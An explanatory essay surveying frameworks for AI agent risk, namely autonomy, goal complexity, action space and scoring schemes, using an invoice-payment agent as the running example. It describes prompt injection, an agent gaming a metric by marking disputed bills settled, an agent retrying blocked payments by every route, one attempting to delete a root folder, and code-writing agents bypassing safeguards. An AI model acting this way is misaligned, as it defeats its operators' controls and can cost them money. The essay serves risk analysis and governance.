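# What makes AI agents risky: autonomy, goal complexity and available actions

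## What an AI agent is and how its risk can be broken down

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses its own next steps toward a goal and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, for example to search an inbox, add up a column, send an email or move money. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent can pay a bill where a chatbot can only explain how to, so an agent's errors can cost money before anyone has read its output. Researchers disagree about whether the main danger comes from how independently agents act, how complex their goals are, which actions they can take, or how these factors combine.

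The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Simon Willison, a programmer, defines it as a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve a goal, and notes that people outside the technical field often mean something closer to a replacement for an employee. The technical definition is the useful one here because developers can change each component it describes.

### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The model on its own only produces text. Some of that text is a request, in a fixed format, to run a certain tool with certain inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*,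 an earlier guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. It also mentions a common safeguard, a stopping condition such as a maximum number of turns.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might receive a $4,200 invoice by email from a paper merchant. It extracts the supplier, amount and due date, and looks up the matching purchase order in the accounting system. The order is for $3,900, so the agent searches older emails and finds a notice about a delivery surcharge that accounts for the difference. It prepares the payment and asks a clerk to approve it. After the clerk agrees, the agent sends the instruction to the bank and records the payment. The model chose to search the old emails because the amounts didn't match. Nobody had programmed that step, so it would not have happened in a workflow, where the steps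 are fixed in advance.

Companies already sell parts of this. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that watches a mailbox for invoices, matches each one to a known supplier and drafts the accounting entry, but never posts an invoice without a person's approval. In October 2026 the payments company BILL went further, announcing with Visa and Billtrust a live pilot in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' own web portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*).

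In any such system, the model works with instructions, memory, an environment and permissions. Instructions define its job and what it should avoid. Memory stores information that would otherwise be lost between sessions, such as that one supplier always bills in euros. The environment is the set of files, websites and systems the agent can reach. Permissions are what the company has authorised the agent to do, which may be narrower than what it is technically able to do. For example, the finance director may authorise payments up to $5,000 while the agent holds a bank login with no limit. If the $5,000 limit exists only in the instructions, the agent could still make a $50,000 payment that it isn't authorised to make.

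Human approval usually works action by action. In Anthropic's products, users can always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A cautious company might let the invoice agent read the mailbox freely, require a clerk's approval for each payment, and block it from deleting accounting records.

### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute has catalogued the tools that developers publish for agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) says that three properties determine what an agent can do and identifies what determines each one, so readers can ask what a developer would have to change.

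Autonomy is how far an agent acts without direction, approval or control from a person or another system. Stein attributes it to the agent's configuration, not its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published for companies deploying agents, describes levels of autonomy that can be applied to the invoice agent. At the lowest level, a person directs and approves every step. At higher levels, the agent needs approval before any payment, then only for payments above a set amount. At the highest level, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. A developer can therefore increase the invoice agent's autonomy without new software, by raising the approval threshold or replacing a written procedure with an instruction to use its own judgement.

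How much an agent does alone depends mostly on its configuration, but also on how often the model stops without being required to. Anthropic trains its models to pause when the user's intent is unclear. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. Two invoice agents with identical settings could therefore differ in how much they do alone.

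Goal complexity is how far an agent can pursue goals that it must break into many steps, balance against each other and adapt over time. Keeping all suppliers paid for a year, while taking worthwhile early-payment discounts and never letting the cash balance fall below $500,000, requires much more of this ability than paying one invoice by Friday. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) identifies the features that make a goal more complex: subgoals, a longer plan, trade-offs between several aims, and constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen". A developer raises goal complexity by choosing a more capable model, giving it a larger context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or adding memory that carries the plan from one session to the next.

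Goal-directedness is how strongly an agent's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, whatever that outcome is. It is easy to confuse with goal complexity, but an agent can pursue even a simple goal persistently. For example, an invoice agent told to empty its queue might retry a rejected payment by every route it can find.

An agent's action space, sometimes called its "affordances", is the set of actions it can take. It depends mainly on the agent's tools and permissions. With a narrow action space, the invoice agent can read the mailbox and write drafts. If it also has a tool that edits the supplier register, it can change the account to which money goes, and with a bank connection it can send the money. A web browser expands the action space far more because it is a general-purpose tool that allows a wide range of actions not listed in advance. Credentials matter as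 much as the tool itself. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a browser only if the user also supplies the login. Similarly, without the bank password, an invoice agent with a browser can do little on the bank's website beyond reading the home page.

A wide action space can weaken a company's financial controls. Companies commonly have one person add a supplier and another release the money, so that a thief needs an accomplice. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can bring those separate controls under a single identity.

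The three properties can vary independently. A developer can remove every approval step without giving the agent new tools, or connect the agent to a bank account while still requiring a clerk to approve each payment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a longer list, which includes efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters) and generality (the range of tasks and domains in which it works well).

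### Four ways harm arises

An AI agent can send a payment to the wrong account for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the causes into four areas: misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks.

In their definition, misuse occurs when the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A dishonest employee might tell the invoice agent to pay a company that exists only on paper. Stein's wider definition also includes outsiders who manipulate someone else's agent, often through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. The wider definition fits the invoice agent better because its job is to open documents from other companies. Fraudsters already target the people who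 do this work. Business email compromise, in which criminals use email to trick firms into sending them money, caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

A mistake is when the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent might misread a decimal point, or pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, deals with mistakes fairly well, and they set mistakes aside. But their concern is harm on a scale that threatens humanity, and a finance department might well lose more to mistakes than to anything else on the list.

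Misalignment is a mismatch between what an agent pursues and what its users or developers intended. Suppose the company measures the invoice agent by the number of overdue bills, and the agent starts marking disputed bills as settled. The count falls, but the suppliers remain unpaid. Shah and colleagues use the term only for cases in which the system knowingly goes against the developer's intent, though they define "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases instilled by training. This makes misalignment hard to distinguish from a mistake, because the difference depends on what the model knew, and the payment records are not enough to determine that.

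Structural harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and correcting just one of them would not have prevented it. For example, thousands of companies might run payment agents on the same few models. If a rumour about a bank led these agents to move their firms' cash on the same morning, the bank could fail even if each transfer was prudent. Stein discusses such "agent bank runs" and adds that structural risks from agents remain mostly theoretical.

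The four areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues say. For example, if an agent pays a forged invoice because it misread the supplier's name, the loss results from both misuse and a mistake.

### A bookkeeping formula

A little arithmetic helps to keep the properties and the harms apart. The formula below is an aid to thinking and not an empirical finding:

**expected harm = the sum, over every available action, of (chance that the agent attempts it) × (chance that nobody stops it) × (damage done)**

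The formula refines the common rule, used by IMDA, that risk is a function of likelihood and impact. It splits likelihood into the chance that an action is attempted and the chance that the attempt is not stopped, because the two have different causes. Harmless actions add nothing to the sum.

Suppose the invoice agent can do three harmful things in a given month. A clerk reviews payments and changes to bank details and catches half of the bad ones, but nobody reviews outgoing email. The figures are invented.

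| Action | Chance of attempt | Chance nobody stops it | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a genuine invoice twice | 20% | 50% | $4,000 | $400 |
| Switch a supplier's bank details to a fraudster's account and pay | 1% | 50% | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Email a confidential price list to an outsider | 2% | 100% | $10,000 | $200 |
| **Total for the month** | | | | **$1,600** |

The action space determines which rows the table has. If the developer removes the agent's ability to edit bank details, and no other tool can achieve the same result, the second row disappears and the total falls to $600. This prevents the harm whether it would have come from a forged email, a misreading or a misaligned goal.

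The model and its goals determine the first column, which is how likely the model is to attempt a harmful act when it has the chance. Researchers call this propensity. With the same tools and the same clerk, a model with half the propensity in every row would bring the total to $800.

Autonomy mostly decides the second column. Without the clerk, every figure there becomes 100% and the total rises to $3,000. How much the clerk reduces the total is an empirical question, and the best data come from software work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17%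 of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so a clerk protecting their employer's money may do better. But if the clerk did no better than the testers, the monthly total would be about $2,620, not far below the figure without a clerk, even though the agent would nominally have low autonomy.

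The table's columns are less independent than they look. IMDA expects more autonomy to make an agent less predictable and so more prone to error, which would raise the first column as well as the second. It lists task complexity as a source of error for the same reason. Tools can also affect attempts, because an agent that reads the open web will meet more injected instructions than one confined to internal files. IMDA counts access to external systems under both likelihood and impact. Some harms require a combination of actions. Reading a price list and sending an email are each harmless, but together they can leak the list, and a complete table would need a row for every dangerous sequence. Structural harm fits the table worst, because the damage from one agent's withdrawal depends on how many other agents withdraw that day.

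The formula also doesn't show which factor deserves the most attention, because the factors multiply and halving any one of them halves the risk in that row. The choice depends on how much each factor varies between agents, how well anyone can estimate it before something goes wrong, and how hard it is to reduce. Property-based analysis starts from features of the agent, such as its autonomy or its goals. Action-based analysis starts from what the agent is able to do in its setting. Stein's case for action-based analysis is that the model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. One could equally reply that a bank connection does no damage until a model misuses it. The dispute is over which of these deserves the most attention, and whether the answer is the same for all agents or differs between the invoice agent and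 an agent that writes code or runs a laboratory.

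## The view that risk follows from a profile of properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turned property-based analysis into a scoring scheme. They compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and settled on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5, and an agent's four scores form its "agentic profile". They want the profile to supplement existing AI regulation by overall level of risk (as in the EU AI Act) and by sector. Two agents in the same risk tier may need different oversight if one acts without supervision and the other pursues goals that people can't easily check.

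### The four scales

Three of the properties have simple scales. The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. The "principal" is the person or group the agent acts for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
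| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works across most domains of human thought |
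| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task that people do |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, the top level, undesirable unless the system is contained, aligned and limited in what it can do. They also suggest more exact measures that others could develop, such as using the time a person would need for the same task as a proxy for goal complexity.

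An assessor scores efficacy in two steps, first judging how much the agent can change its environment. A minor impact is local and temporary, an intermediate one is substantial and lasting, and a comprehensive one approaches full control. The assessor then identifies the type of environment. A simulated environment is a closed and often resettable space, such as a game. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do with it. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects. The following matrix gives the efficacy score.

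| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the first row, each step down or to the right in the matrix adds one point. An agent with complete control of a sealed simulation, for example, scores 3, the same as an agent with a minor effect on the physical world, even though the first can't hurt anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls. They also accept that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

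### Four systems and their scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
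| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start the games and deal with technical problems, so it gets 3 for autonomy. It gets only 1 for efficacy because its moves affect nothing outside the game. Waymo's car gets 4 for efficacy because it changes the physical world in ways that are hard or impossible to reverse, and 4 for goal complexity because it balances safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route. Its generality is low because it only drives.

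ChatGPT-3.5 has no tools but scores 2 for efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Claude scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the difference in efficacy to tools and the difference in goal complexity to stronger reasoning. But Claude is also a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tools.

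### Scoring the invoice agent

The same scales apply to the invoice agent from the first section, though these scores are only illustrative. Suppose it reads the mailbox and the accounting system and drafts payments, which a clerk then types into the bank's website. Its autonomy is 3 because it does most of the work alone but depends on the clerk for the critical decision. Its efficacy is 2 because it affects the world only through the clerk, who can easily discard a draft. Its goal complexity is 3 because it breaks each invoice into subgoals (find the order, explain any difference, prepare the payment) and pursues them fairly directly. Its generality is 2 because bookkeeping is a family of related tasks.

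The company now gives the agent one new tool, a bank connection, and the clerk approves each payment with a click. This changes only the agent's efficacy, which rises from 2 to 3 because the agent can make a lasting change itself, raising its impact from minor to intermediate.

| Version of the invoice agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts payments; a clerk enters them | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
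| Sends payments; a clerk approves each one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sends payments; a clerk handles only exceptions | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last version is harder to score. Its environment isn't mediated, because routine payments no longer pass through a person. It isn't physical under the definition above, because a bank transfer doesn't involve tangible objects, and the money is certainly not simulated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude a 3 even though it could make some changes directly through other software, and by that precedent the invoice agent would also get a 3. It would get a 4 if the bank account counted as part of the physical world. This is a serious gap in the scale, because most AI agents are meant to act directly on digital systems. In one of their own examples of a large difference in efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades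 with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

The example also shows that the scales overlap. A person's involvement affects both how autonomous the agent is and whether its environment is mediated, so removing the clerk can raise two scores even though the company has changed only one setting.

Other tools might change more of the profile. With a web browser, the agent could also book travel or answer customers, and an assessor might raise its generality to 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity too, because the agent can update its picture of the world instead of relying on its training. Stein disagrees, saying goal complexity doesn't depend on tools. The disagreement is partly about what "pursuing" a goal means. An agent told to find the cheapest paper supplier may plan well without current prices, but it can't achieve the goal.

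### What the scores imply for oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match the strength of supervision to the agent's autonomy. An agent at level 1 may need only a periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. The invoice agent would need the stronger supervision once the company stopped requiring approval for routine payments.

Efficacy determines how much protection an agent's surroundings need. Agents that act on the physical world, such as robots or systems that control infrastructure, need impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures because they can cause material harm.

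Goal complexity affects whether anyone can check the agent's work. To test an agent that summarises documents, a developer can compare its summaries with ones that people wrote. The developer has no such reference for an agent that manages a company's cash for a year, since a decision that looks wasteful in March may prove sensible in November. For such agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they can't easily judge themselves, and interpretability, which tries to make a model's internal reasoning visible.

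An agent's generality affects who should write the rules for it. A regulator for one sector can deal with a specialised agent, but a general agent may carry problems from one sector to another or behave unexpectedly when used in ways nobody planned for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect generality with job losses, because a more general agent could replace a wider range of workers.

In terms of the formula from the first section, autonomy and efficacy affect whether anyone stops a harmful act and how much damage it does, but none of the four scores measures propensity. Two agents could have identical profiles even if one tried to pay fraudsters ten times as often as the other.

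### Where the list came from

Two earlier papers used similar lists. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, "particularly in combination". They are the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world without a person in between (directness of impact), acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time (long-term planning). A search engine scores low on these for someone writing a literature review, because the user must choose the queries, read the papers and take the notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

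Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They consider many factory robots autonomous, because the robots run for long periods without an operator, but not agents, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. On this view, a long unsupervised run is worrying only if the system can also choose its methods and affect other things.

Their main concern was harm to society that builds up from many small decisions. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also argue that social media systems that plan over long periods have an incentive to change users' preferences if that raises the metrics they optimise. The rent example depends on how widely landlords used the algorithm, which isn't one of the four characteristics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly fill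 this gap by saying that efficacy jumps when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Also in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper aimed at companies that build and deploy agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines "agenticness" as how well a system can adapt to reach difficult goals in complex environments with little supervision. It splits this into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability (how well the system copes with the unexpected) and independent execution. Environmental complexity covers the number of domains, people and external tools involved, as well as the length of the task.

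The table matches the three lists by subject. The matches are approximate because the authors draw the boundaries in different places.

| Subject | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Finding its own method | Underspecification | Adaptability | Split between autonomy and goal complexity |
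| What it can aim for | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
| Surroundings and effects on them | Partly directness of impact | Environmental complexity | Efficacy |
| Breadth | Not listed | Partly goal and environmental complexity | Generality |

Only the 2025 list has a separate score for how much an agent can change its environment. But it has no score for goal-directedness, so an agent that gives up after a rejected payment could get the same profile as one that tries every possible way around the rejection.

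Shavit and colleagues illustrate the risks with a shopping agent. A user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They say the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have declined to let it make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent. Only the first remedy changes the model. The others limit what the agent can do or check it before it acts, so although Shavit and colleagues define agents by their properties, much of the protection they describe comes from permissions.

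The lists also keep changing. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties to define an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reprint Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy and generality scales but organise their survey around five different dimensions, including learning and the ability to stay consistent over time. The lists vary partly because they come mostly from definitions of the word "agent" rather than records of harm, and a property that is essential to being an agent can still be a poor predictor of damage.

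### What developers blame

People who build agents see failures that outsiders don't. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, each for about an hour. Before the interview, the developers chose the principles that concerned them most for their product, such as reliability or accountability, and rated how relevant various risks were. In the interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks. They then diagrammed one risk that their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

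Lee and colleagues grouped part of the results under four characteristics that closely match Shavit and colleagues' list. The table shows how many of the 35 developers raised the risk associated with each characteristic and how many described limiting that characteristic as a safeguard.

| Characteristic | Associated risk | Raised the risk | Limited the characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent breaks its rules | 8 | 7 |
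| Environment complexity | Attacks on, or misuse of, connected tools and data | 10 | 8 |
| Goal complexity | Inaccurate results | 19 | 5 |
| Adaptability | Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 | 15 |

The developers explained how they think each characteristic causes trouble. Many agents get their rules only as written instructions, which one developer said "are not really constraints" because an agent can violate them. Another reported that a security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. On goal complexity, developers said that errors compound over a long task. One refused to accept a success rate below 80% because, below that rate, the agent would harm the system it was supposed to help.

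The figures count how many people mentioned a risk, not how often it caused harm or how much, so the property with the highest count, goal complexity, isn't necessarily the most dangerous. A deleted root folder may be far rarer than a wrong answer but do far more damage. Inaccurate results are common and customers notice them, and Lee and colleagues found that developers prioritized risks that threatened their product's success and paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy.

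Interviews can also suggest mechanisms that experiments could test. For example, if errors compound, lengthening a task while keeping the tools the same should raise the failure rate. The interviews can't separate the properties in this way, because a harder job often also brings more tools, steps and data. Lee and colleagues sorted the interview material into characteristics themselves, so the table partly reflects their categories. All the participants worked for one company and had dealt with agents' risks, which probably made them more alert than most developers.

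The number of developers who described limiting a property didn't track the number who linked it to risk. Fifteen described limiting adaptability, for instance by replacing the agent's free choice with a fixed workflow, but only five described giving the agent easier goals. Developers may be reluctant to simplify the job that customers are paying for. The diagrams covered just one risk per developer, so these numbers are a rough guide at best. Twelve developers said that safeguards could make an agent perform worse, and one described the trade-off as letting users do things without letting them "shoot themselves in the foot".

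### Combining the scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no weights for the four properties and no rule for combining them, and these choices affect how the systems they profile compare. Waymo totals 14 and Claude 13 if every property counts equally, but Claude leads by 19 to 18 if generality counts three times. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes an even bigger difference. Claude's total is about twice AlphaGo's when the scores are added (13 against 7), but 18 times as high when they are multiplied (108 against 6). The levels are ranks, like places in a race, so the scales don't determine which method is correct.

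Later schemes supply a rule but still depend on someone's judgement. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a weighted average of four scores from 1 to 3, for autonomy, reversibility, "blast radius" (how far damage spreads) and how readily the system's policy changes. Each institution chooses its own weights, and a result of 2.5 or more makes certain controls mandatory. One of the paper's examples, a trading agent that keeps learning as it trades, scores 3 for autonomy, 2 or 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for changeability. With equal weights and a reversibility score of 2, the result is exactly 2.5, so the controls are mandatory. An institution that gave blast radius 40% of the weight and the other three 20% each would get 2.4, and the controls would not be mandatory.

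Averages can also hide a single severe problem. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on a twelfth averages less than 1.2. For this reason, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) keeps the highest individual score as well as the average of its twelve dimensions.

A profile doesn't need a total score if it is used only to choose kinds of oversight, because each score has its own remedies. But a regulator with a small staff needs a total when it has to decide which of two agents to inspect first.

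### How much of the profile is about tools

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that efficacy depends largely on the environment and on an agent's tools, so the same model can have very different profiles in different products. Their list therefore already contains part of the action-based view, but it lacks detail. For example, the definitions don't clearly separate an invoice agent that can send up to $5,000 from one that can empty the account, when both make lasting changes through the same bank connection. They suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve the matrix, and mention empowerment, a measure of how far an agent can influence its own future inputs, as one way to make impact more precise.

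When researchers apply these scores, an agent's tools also affect its scores on the other properties. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used similar properties to choose 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates. They required at least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. For goal complexity, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general description of the task. For interaction with the environment, it needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools. An agent without tools would therefore fail the test of goal complexity however well it planned, though these tests are sensible for outsiders, who can't measure planning ability directly.

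The zero for observation-only agents is another weak point. An agent that can read confidential emails and search the web might leak a price list by typing it into a search box, and one that only reports to a manager might mislead that manager into a bad decision. A careful assessor could avoid the problem by following the example of ChatGPT-3.5, which scores 2 because its words influence people. "Observation only" would then cover only agents that communicate with nobody, and hardly any useful agent would qualify. But a company could easily assume that an agent with read-only tools counts as observation-only. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes weights for individual tools and avoids the zero. It gives 0.5 to a tool that reads internal data, 1 to one that reads external data, and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

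Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a general reply to such objections, which is that the efficacy scores are heuristics for use in advance and a precise assessment has to examine how a specific system can or can't influence the world, including in its particular sector. They also say that profiles change whenever a developer adds tools, memory or reasoning, and recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They leave open when a modified agent becomes a different agent that needs a new profile.

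The reply is reasonable, and a rough profile has practical advantages. Staufer and colleagues could screen agents from public information alone, although they found no such information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. But anyone who accepts the reply also accepts much of the rival view. Reassessing the invoice agent after it gets a bank connection means finding out which accounts it can reach, how much it can send and whether anyone can reverse a payment, and an action-based analysis would begin with the same questions.

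## The view that autonomy matters most

Autonomy is one of four scores in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, consider it the most important. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that risks to people grow as users give up control to an agent. They want developers to build only agents that leave people some control.

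### Giving up control step by step

Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of agent. At each level, the model takes over a decision that people made at the level below. The invoice examples are not from their paper.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises an invoice |
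| Router | Which ready-made path to follow | How each path works | Sorts invoices into "pay" and "query" |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, with what inputs | Which functions the program performs | Looks up an order by its number |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Searches old emails, then prepares a payment |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | Nothing | Writes and runs its own payment program |

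Up to the fourth level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs code can supply a missing function itself. If the invoice agent has no email tool but has a code runner and a network connection, it may need only a few lines of code to send an email. Mitchell and colleagues single out such agents because these agents can create security breaches that developers didn't foresee and might write a process that gets around a safeguard.

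To compare benefits with risks, they collected descriptions of agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified 14 values in this material, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how more autonomy would affect each one. They conclude that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For example, an agent that operates a screen like a person can delete files or spend money using a stored card without triggering a warning.

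Accuracy is already a weakness of the underlying models, and autonomy makes it worse. When a simple processor gets a figure wrong, a person can check the text and correct it. A multi-step agent acts on the wrong figure, and each further step makes the original error harder to find. Autonomy could increase or reduce efficiency, because a more autonomous agent saves more time when it is right but leaves more to fix when it is wrong.

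One harm can also lead to others. In the paper's example, an outsider hijacks an agent to steal confidential information, then uses it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims.

Mitchell and colleagues didn't count incidents or weigh the 14 values against each other, so their conclusion rests on judgement. They say they found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, but their appendix lists complete automation of complex processes as a benefit. They have a stronger case when they claim that an agent that leaves people some control offers a better balance of benefit and risk than a fully autonomous one.

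### Levels based on the user's role

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role its user plays.

| Level | User's role | How the invoice agent might work |
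|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the queue, and the clerk can take over any invoice |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the queue but asks the clerk for advice, such as which disputed bills matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential payment |
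| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same request at each of their five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

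They are less strict than Mitchell and colleagues about the top level. They say its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they would consider it in a closed environment, or for material so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

These two scales can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Suppose a company tries two versions of the invoice agent. The first has a fixed set of tools and pays every invoice without approval. A clerk can only watch the log and switch the agent off. The second writes its own programs to match and pay invoices, but a clerk must approve each program before it runs.

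| Version | Mitchell and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools, no approval | Fourth of five (multi-step agent) | Fifth of five (observer) |
| Writes its own code, clerk approves each program | Fifth of five (fully autonomous) | Fourth of five at most (approver) |

Mitchell and colleagues' table puts the second version at the top because it creates and runs new code. The first is more autonomous by Feng and colleagues' standard because nobody has a say in its payments. Which one is riskier depends largely on whether the clerk can read code.

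Mitchell and colleagues could reply that their written definition covers only agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints", and that the clerk's approval is such a constraint. But then whether an agent belongs in the top level would depend on supervision as well as code. A code runner is also a general-purpose tool, so part of their case against autonomy is a case against a very wide action space.

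The choice of scale affects whether any existing agents count as fully autonomous. Lassiter and Bent repeat a 2025 judgement that no such agents are in operation yet. But coding agents that write and run programs are ordinary products, and they fit the description of full autonomy in Mitchell and colleagues' table.

### Measuring autonomy

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to grade agents by reading their source code without running them. Inspection costs less than a live test and can't cause harm while it is under way. They graded applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

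Two of the attributes concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how freely the system's agents interact, how often they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Many of the grades follow directly from settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting can make an agent consult the user after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

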